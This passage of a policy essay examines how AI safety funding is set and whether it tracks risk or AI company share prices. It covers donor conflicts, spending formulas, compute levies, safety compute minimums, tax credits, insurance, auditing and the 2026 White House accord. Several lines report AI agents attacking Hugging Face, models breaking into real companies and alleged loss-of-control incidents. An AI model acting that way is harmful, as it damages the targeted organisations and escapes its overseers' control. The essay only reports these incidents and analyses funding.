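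Coefficient Giving has a milder form of this problem. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. A higher share price would still leave more money for charity. Coefficient Giving also recently approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A donor with ties to Anthropic is therefore paying people who investigate Anthropic's main rival. There is no sign that this influenced the investigation, but OpenAI could reasonably ask whether the same donor would pay for an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic.

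The conflict is more direct at the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that provides almost all its wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some leaders of other foundations doubt the OpenAI Foundation's independence. At Anthropic, employees who pledge shares to charity also gain influence, because they receive special votes almost in proportion to their pledges, according to thezvi.

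AI wealth also funds opposition to safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly slow AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and its founders gave the group another $50 million. A boom in AI shares can therefore increase funding for both supporters and opponents of safety rules.

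Defenders of this kind of funding reply that it arrives when people need it. If AI advances quickly, AI companies become more valuable and their owners can give more, just as the danger grows. If progress stalls, there is less money but also less danger. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its chair said in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

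This argument has some force, and it gives such funding an advantage over money from cryptocurrency, whose price has little to do with AI. But share prices depend on expected profits, which can fall while the danger grows. Investors became less enthusiastic about AI in autumn 2026 partly because they feared that data centres would become harder to build after the US midterm elections, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). Models had not become any safer in the meantime. A serious accident would probably lower share prices while increasing the need for safety work.

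The money may also come too late. Organisations need time to hire people and learn what works, so Coefficient Giving values money received today more than money received in two years. If AI becomes dangerous in 2028, a donation that arrives that year can pay for tests and extra staff, but it can't replace three years of earlier research.

### How much would be enough?

There is no agreed estimate of how much spending on AI safety is needed, but two proposals are often quoted. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its economic output in 2020 to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of the population. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

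His method weighs the cost of safety spending against the value that people place on staying alive. In simplified form, the best amount to spend each year is

spending per person = η × δ × V

Here δ is the chance that AI kills everyone in a given year, and V is the value of a life, which US agencies put at around $10 million based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The elasticity η measures how well the spending works. If η is 0.1, spending 1 percent more reduces the risk by 0.1 percent. The rule follows from spending until one more dollar saves a dollar's worth of expected life.

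The table applies this simplified rule to a few invented values. The percentages are shares of US output per person, at about $90,000.

| Yearly risk (δ) | Spending works poorly (η = 0.02) | Spending works better (η = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 (0.02%) | $100 (0.1%) |
| 0.1% | $200 (0.2%) | $1,000 (1.1%) |
| 1% | $2,000 (2.2%) | $10,000 (11%) |

Jones's own results vary just as widely. In some cases the best amount to spend is nothing, because the money would do too little good, and in others it is well over 10 percent of output. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his conclusion as at least 1 percent of output a year, which would be about $300 billion in the United States. This leaves out the lives of future generations, and counting them would raise the amount.

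That is more than 150 times what donors may commit in 2026, which is $1.8 billion, or about $5 per American. With η at 0.1, $5 would be the right amount only if the yearly risk were about 1 in 190,000, far lower than most experts who worry about AI would estimate. Adding developers' own safety spending would narrow the gap, but probably not by much.

Nobody knows δ or η, and the answer is proportional to both. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* makes the more basic objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have. The value of a life may also be the wrong measure, since economists estimate it from small risks to individuals, such as those of a dangerous job, and extinction is a different kind of loss. And the $300 billion isn't necessarily a research budget, because much of it could be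 income a country gives up by accepting slower AI progress, as it gave up income by closing shops in 2020.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the figure even higher. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the very low odds suggested by Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. But that figure assumes the spending would remove the risk completely. Someone who would pay $10,000 for a certain cure might pay only $100 for a pill that works one time in a hundred. Today's safety research is much closer to the pill, so the figure is an upper limit on a sensible budget.

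The other proposal is simpler. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large AI companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, less than a fifth of the proposed share. Applying the rule doesn't require estimating the chance of disaster, and an auditor could check compliance if developers agreed on what counts as safety.

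But nobody has derived the figure of one third from the size of the risk, and it would tie safety spending to the market. Suppose chips become more expensive and a developer's research budget rises from $3 billion to $4 billion for the same work. Its safety target rises from $1 billion to $1.33 billion, although its models are no more dangerous. If a new algorithm then halves the cost of training, the target could fall while the models stay just as dangerous. A third also seems too much for a company whose models can do little harm, and it may be too little for one about to build a model it can't control.

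Neither proposal is a reliable guide to exactly how much society should spend on safety. But very different methods suggest that current spending is much too low. One would need to be confident that the risk is tiny, or that safety research hardly works, to think otherwise.

### Testing for decoupling

Safety funding is decoupled from risk if it moves with markets or donors' wealth while the risk stays the same or moves differently. The table compares the available figures. The 2025 and 2026 valuations come from tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu*, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, and reports of Anthropic's listing. The incident count comes from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the 2023 funding figure from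 Longterm Wiki.

| Year | Safety funding | AI company valuations | Signs of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future Fund spends $132 million on all its causes, then fails | OpenAI about $20 billion | ChatGPT released after FTX fails |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy about $46 million | OpenAI $29 billion early in the year | GPT-4 released; leading researchers warn of extinction |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy $168 million | OpenAI $157 billion, Anthropic about $18 billion | First reasoning models |
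| 2025 | Coefficient Giving $351 million | OpenAI about $500 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion in March | Developers can't rule out that models help make biological weapons |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving over $1 billion expected | OpenAI $1.25 trillion, Anthropic $1.5 trillion | Models break into real companies; California alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI |

The apparent jump in funding from 2023 to 2024 is unreliable because the two figures almost certainly cover different things. The $46 million for 2023 comes from an outside count that put all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million. The organisation's own figure for 2024 alone is half that total.

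From 2024 onwards, everything in the table rises together. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's safety commitments doubled and OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled. At its earlier rate of doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon would also have slightly more than tripled in a year. The growth in safety funding therefore matches the growth in company values about as well as it matches the growth in capability.

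Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. This explanation involves both risk and the market, so it doesn't settle which one the spending follows. The two are also hard to separate, because Coefficient Giving counts AI companies' revenue growth as evidence that transformative AI may come soon. If a donor judges the danger partly by how well AI companies are doing, its spending will follow the market even if it cares only about risk.

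Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says its total giving rose by over 50 percent in 2025, while its AI safety commitments rose by 109 percent, so AI safety probably took a larger share. Its biosecurity grants also rose, from $30 million to $65 million. If donors had only become richer, they could have given more to every cause in proportion. The uneven growth therefore suggests that concern about catastrophic risk had some effect apart from donors' wealth, although the expectation of future donations to AI safety could have had a similar effect.

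The collapse of FTX is the best evidence that donors' wealth affects safety funding, because donors whose wealth came from FTX lost it for reasons unrelated to AI. A capital shock can therefore cut safety funding even when the risk hasn't fallen. Few donors lose everything in a week, though, so we can't infer from FTX how much ordinary changes in share prices matter.

A few years of data can't show whether safety funding follows risk or the market. The four figures for Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving give only three yearly changes, one of them unreliable, and risk and the market both rose each time. The totals also depend on when a few large grants go through. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2025. That was the month after developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies, but the timing doesn't show that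 the incidents prompted the commitment, because large grants usually take months to prepare and Anthropic's coming listing was also big news that summer.

The fall in AI shares offers a better test. Researchers could compare how much donors whose wealth depends on AI companies give in 2027 with how much other donors give. If only the first group cuts back while serious incidents continue, their loss of wealth is probably the reason. If both groups give more after new incidents, whatever happens to share prices, that would suggest they are responding to the risk.

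### When there is more money than people

Extra funding also can't buy much more safety research if there is nobody to do it. Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has tried to speed up by requiring approval from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

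Suppose a field employs 2,000 people at a cost of $300,000 each, including their share of computing and offices, or $600 million a year. Funding then triples to $1.8 billion, but the field can only train and recruit enough people to grow by 30 percent. Employing 2,600 people at the old rate costs $780 million, which leaves more than $1 billion. Donors can hold it for later, spend it on compute, pay higher salaries or fund weaker projects. A fall in funding from $1.8 billion to $1 billion would then do little immediate harm, while a fall to $500 million would lead to layoffs.

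Safety groups may need to pay higher salaries because they recruit from the same small pool as developers whose pay rises with their share prices. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets for both pay and compute. Part of any increase in funding therefore covers the rising cost of the same work. If salaries and chip rents both rose by 40 percent, a group would need 40 percent more money to do the same amount of research, so its safety spending would grow even though its research did not.

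New money can also move people between safety organisations without increasing the number who work on safety. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is nearly twice the institute's 2025 budget, though it presumably covers several years. Irving may achieve more with it than he could in government, but the institute has to replace him.

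## Can safety funding be tied to risk?

Donors and governments can tie safety funding to things that usually rise with risk, such as AI share prices or the amount of compute in use. But each of these can fall while the risk stays high. The laws and voluntary agreements of late 2026 don't include such a link, and none of those described below sets an amount that a developer must spend on safety. The table compares the main options.

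| Mechanism | Who pays | What makes the money rise | Effect of a market crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission hedging | Donors, by taking more investment risk | AI share prices | Large loss |
| Levy on chips or compute | Developers and their customers | Chip sales or chip use | Loss, smaller if the levy is on use |
| Minimum share of compute | Developers | The developer's total compute | Little, while the chips keep running |
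| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Safety spending that developers claim | Little help to companies without profits |
| Fines | Developers that break rules | Proven violations | A failing company may not pay |
| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | Insurers' estimates of future claims | Little, unless developers drop their cover |
| Reserve fund | Whoever pays in during good years | A trigger chosen in advance | None, if the fund holds safe assets |
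| Ceiling on risk | Developers | Assessors' estimates of the danger | The limit stays, but a poor company may be unable to meet it |

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding investments that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made the case for this in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). She showed that a climate charity that owns oil shares might do better to buy more than to sell them or let its investment managers ignore its mission. If oil companies thrive, they pollute more, and the charity then has more money when its grants can prevent more harm.

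Her argument holds only if the shares do well when the harm grows, an extra dollar of grants does more good at such times, and the charity's purchases give the companies little help. Later writers, including Jonathan Harris and Michael Dickens, extended the idea to mission-correlated investing, which also covers the opposite case, where money does more good when things are going well and the donor should hold investments that rise at those times.

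Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend on AI safety in a few years and can invest it until then in AI shares or a diversified fund. The shares triple if AI advances fast and halve if it doesn't, while the fund grows by 20 percent either way. If the chance of fast progress is 25 percent, the shares grow by 12.5 percent on average, less than the fund. But if a dollar does twice as much good when AI advances fast, and each dollar in that case is counted double, the shares are worth $187.5 million on average and the fund $150 million.

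The next table shows how much more useful a dollar has to be in the fast case for AI shares to beat the fund.

| Chance of fast progress | Average change in AI shares | Usefulness of a dollar needed in the fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −25% | 3.5 times as high |
| 25% | +12.5% | 1.17 times as high |
| 40% | +50% | 0.58 times as high |

In the last row, AI shares are the better choice even if money is less useful in the fast case, because they are a good investment. To choose them in the first row, a donor would need to be confident that money will be far more useful if AI advances fast. That isn't obvious, since research funded at the last minute may come too late.

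The calculation also assumes that the last million dollars does as much good as the first. If instead each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, putting everything into AI shares is worse than the fund. With a 25 percent chance of fast progress and spending twice as valuable in that case, the donor should put about 29 percent into AI shares. That would leave $171 million if AI advances fast and $100 million if it doesn't.

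The hedge fails if AI shares fall while the risk stays high, perhaps because a serious accident frightens investors. For the donor who puts everything into AI shares, the fund is better if those shares halve in more than 30 percent of the worlds where AI advances fast. When they halve, the donor would have $50 million instead of $120 million in the worlds it meant to prepare for. A real fund would probably lose money in an AI crash too, so government bonds might protect the donor better.

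Critics also object that buying AI shares helps the companies. If the donor buys from another investor, the company gets no money, although the extra demand may raise its share price slightly and make its next fundraising cheaper. Buying new shares gives the company money directly. A $100 million investment would have paid for about two days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in early 2026. The donor should subtract this small effect from the benefit.

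AI safety as a whole probably has too much of this hedge already, since so much of its promised money depends on the value of AI companies. An additional donor would help more by holding assets that don't lose value when AI companies do.

### A levy on compute

A government could tax chips or computing time and spend the money on safety. Gan notes that Charles Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

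Suppose developers buy 10 million chips a year at $40,000 each. A government could raise $20 billion a year with either a 5 percent levy or a charge of $2,000 a chip, but the two give very different results when the market changes.

| Market | Chips sold | Price | 5% levy raises | $2,000 a chip raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 million | $40,000 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Shortage | 8 million | $80,000 | $32 billion | $16 billion |
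| Glut | 12 million | $20,000 | $12 billion | $24 billion |

In the glut, developers gain the most computing power, but the percentage levy raises the least money. The fixed charge follows the risk more closely, and a charge per unit of computing power would follow it even more closely because chips improve. In a crash, a charge on chips in use would also lose less revenue than one on new orders. None of these charges would rise if a new algorithm made the same chips more dangerous.

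A levy also makes compute more expensive, which improves safety only if safety gets harder fast enough as capability rises (the condition θ > α/β in the compute-price model). Suppose a levy makes a developer buy 10 percent less compute for both performance and safety, and α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds of a safe outcome rise by about 5 percent, even if the government wastes the money. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 2.6 percent, and the research that the levy pays for would have to raise them by about 2.7 percent to make up the loss. The higher price can therefore reduce safety while the revenue increases it, and nobody knows θ well enough to say whether it would.

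A levy in one country would also give developers a reason to rent chips elsewhere, as Chinese companies did under export controls.

Tradable permits are a related idea. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests that a regulator cap the compute for high-stakes training runs and auction permits to use it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If a permit costs $1 million and a run needs 150 permits, or 80 with good safeguards, a developer with good safeguards saves $70 million on permits. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audits and safety testing, particularly in countries that lack them.

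The EU issued too many permits at first in its carbon market and their price crashed, though emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 percent. An AI downturn could similarly crash the price of compute permits, reducing both the revenue they raise and the reward for safeguards. Developers might also split a large training run into pieces small enough to escape the rules.

### Minimum shares for safety

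A government could instead require developers to use part of their compute for safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests starting at about 5 percent and later moving to 25 percent. At that later stage, at least 70 percent would go to outside customers, leaving no more than 5 percent for capability research. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups.

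A minimum of 5 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $450 million, and a minimum of 25 percent would have been $2.2 billion. Anthropic probably spent less than $390 million on compute for safety research in that period. The 5 percent minimum would therefore change little at Anthropic, though it could matter more at a developer that does less safety research.

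A minimum share should survive a fall in revenue fairly well, because developers have to pay for most of their chips anyway. But it doesn't protect salaries. A developer that laid off a third of its safety staff could still meet the minimum by running large experiments of little value.

The share also stays the same as danger changes unless someone adjusts it. AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure models' capabilities and change the minimums accordingly. But a formula that increases funding only after danger rises could support safety research too late. In Gan's model, the safest plans give safety its largest share at the start, even though three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development.

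That result depends partly on his assumption that safety knowledge doesn't go out of date. He points out that in some models of economic growth the opposite happens, and societies move resources towards safety as they get richer. Still, it makes sense to base safety funding on the danger people expect in a few years rather than on what they can already measure.

### Tax credits and fines

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit that pays developers to choose more safety work. He bases it on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Those companies had plenty of money but little reason to spend it on diseases with few patients. Arbel thinks AI developers have the same problem with safety. He says OpenAI gave its safety team only 1 to 2 percent of its compute after promising 20 percent.

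With a 25 percent tax credit, $100 million of safety research would cost a developer $75 million. Congress could tie the credit partly to risk by raising the rate if capability advanced quickly and lowering it if progress stalled. But an ordinary credit reduces a company's tax bill, so a developer with large losses, such as OpenAI, couldn't use it until it made a profit. Unless the government paid such companies in cash, the credit would help the richest developers most.

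A tax deduction would be weaker. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a forum post, considers letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of safety researchers' salaries. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, this would save $42,000 on a salary of $400,000. Its author doubts the idea is promising.

Companies could also relabel other research as safety. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so diverting a modest subsidy to it would make little sense. This doesn't address an easier trick, which is to claim the credit for work the company would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on research that is clearly about safety and $100 million on research that also improves its models. A 25 percent credit is worth $15 million if it covers only the first kind and $40 million if it covers both, even though the research is the same.

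Fines work the other way, by raising the cost of carelessness. The maximum fine varies widely between laws. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every half hour in early 2026. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose model developer's worldwide annual revenue, or about $1 billion for a company with $35 billion in revenue.

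A fine based on revenue still rises and falls with the market, and the money usually goes to the government rather than to safety research. Fines also depend on someone proving that a company broke a rule, so a developer that takes a serious but legal risk pays nothing. After a large enough disaster, the company may no longer exist to be fined.

### Insurance and reserves

Insurance can make developers pay for risk before any harm occurs. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage, the insurer needs to charge at least $100 million a year to cover the expected loss. A safeguard that halves the chance would cut the premium by about $50 million a year, so the developer should buy it if it costs less than that.

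Insurance premiums reflect the risk of catastrophes poorly. If an accident could cause $1 trillion in damage but the policy pays out no more than $5 billion, the premium reflects only 0.5 percent of the possible harm. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one.

The US nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, but they would have to raise the money just after an accident, when investors might be leaving.

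A reserve fund collects money for safety before it is needed. If Anthropic had put 1 percent of the $107 billion it raised in November 2026 into such a fund, the fund would have received more than $1 billion. It could hold government bonds and release money when models reach a chosen capability level, a serious incident occurs, or a developer cuts its safety budget. Unlike a mission hedge, it would still have the money after a crash in AI shares.

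The fund would have to be legally separate from the company, or managers could spend it in a crisis and creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy. Owners of American nuclear plants already put money for dismantling reactors into trusts outside their control. It is also difficult to choose the trigger for releasing the money. One that is too strict leaves the money unused while researchers need it, and one that is too loose may leave the fund empty when the danger comes. A levy on compute could pay into a reserve like this during a boom, so that safety spending wouldn't have to fall when the levy's revenue did.

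### Limiting the risk itself

The other mechanisms use proxies for risk. AI Futures Project also proposes limiting risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to keep that likelihood below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month. A company above the ceiling would have to slow down, withdraw a model or pay for better safeguards.

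Even that ceiling is extremely high. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together have a 42 percent chance of causing a disaster. AI Futures Project contrasts the figure with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the ceiling because it thinks there is a limit to how far the US could reduce the risk while staying ahead of China.

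This approach ties safety spending to risk most closely, but it relies entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A monthly limit also gives developers little reason to pay for research that takes years.

IFP, the think tank that forecast American and Chinese compute, proposes a milder version, in which the government would give companies incentives to move resources to safety research or to wider use of existing AI if automated AI research passed a set danger threshold.

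### What would auditors have to check?

Most of these mechanisms require someone to distinguish safety research from capability research. That is hard because much research is both, and a company knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does. A government can collect a levy without making this distinction, since it only has to count chips or computing time, but it still has to make it when choosing which research to fund. Judging a proposal is probably easier than auditing thousands of experiments inside a company.

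To discourage companies from counting capability research as safety work, AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to publish the code and results of any work that counts towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. But researchers might avoid testing the company's newest models, which most need testing, for fear of revealing how they work. The proposal therefore lets auditors approve some exceptions to the publication rule.

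Larsen and Dean prefer detailed records. Developers would log the chip time, owner and purpose of each job, and AI systems and people would classify the jobs. Any job that improved capability would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. About every two weeks, the developer would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 projects not classified as capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used.

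A sample of 30 projects would usually catch large deceptions but often miss small ones. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute went to capability research, and readers could recognise such projects, the chance that all 30 would look clean is 4 percent. If the figure were 2 percent, the chance would be 55 percent. Repeated samples would catch more, unless the company got better at disguising its projects.

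Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to enforce their proposed 15 percent cap on capability research, which they roughly estimate would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. The same accuracy is much less useful for checking a 5 percent safety minimum. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire required minimum.

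Developers could build on existing records. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies already track how much compute each project uses. It calls for common standards so that outsiders can compare companies' records.

### What companies have to do now

The most prominent recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an outside auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

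The accord sets no amount of money or compute for safety, so a company could comply with a very small safety budget. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

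An executive order Trump signed in June set up government reviews of frontier models before release, but the reviews are voluntary too, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. Laws like these often use compute to determine which models they cover, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) explains, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets how much compute must go to safety. Larsen and Dean suggest that developers could begin publishing their compute accounts in the documents SB 53 already requires, then move them to financial filings, where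 false statements carry heavier penalties.

Congress could go further after the November elections, in which Democrats won large majorities. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but would find it hard to get the 67 needed to override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules. It suggests that measures to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents to Congress have better prospects. Neither measure would set a safety budget, but incident reports would give insurers and risk assessors some of the evidence they lack.
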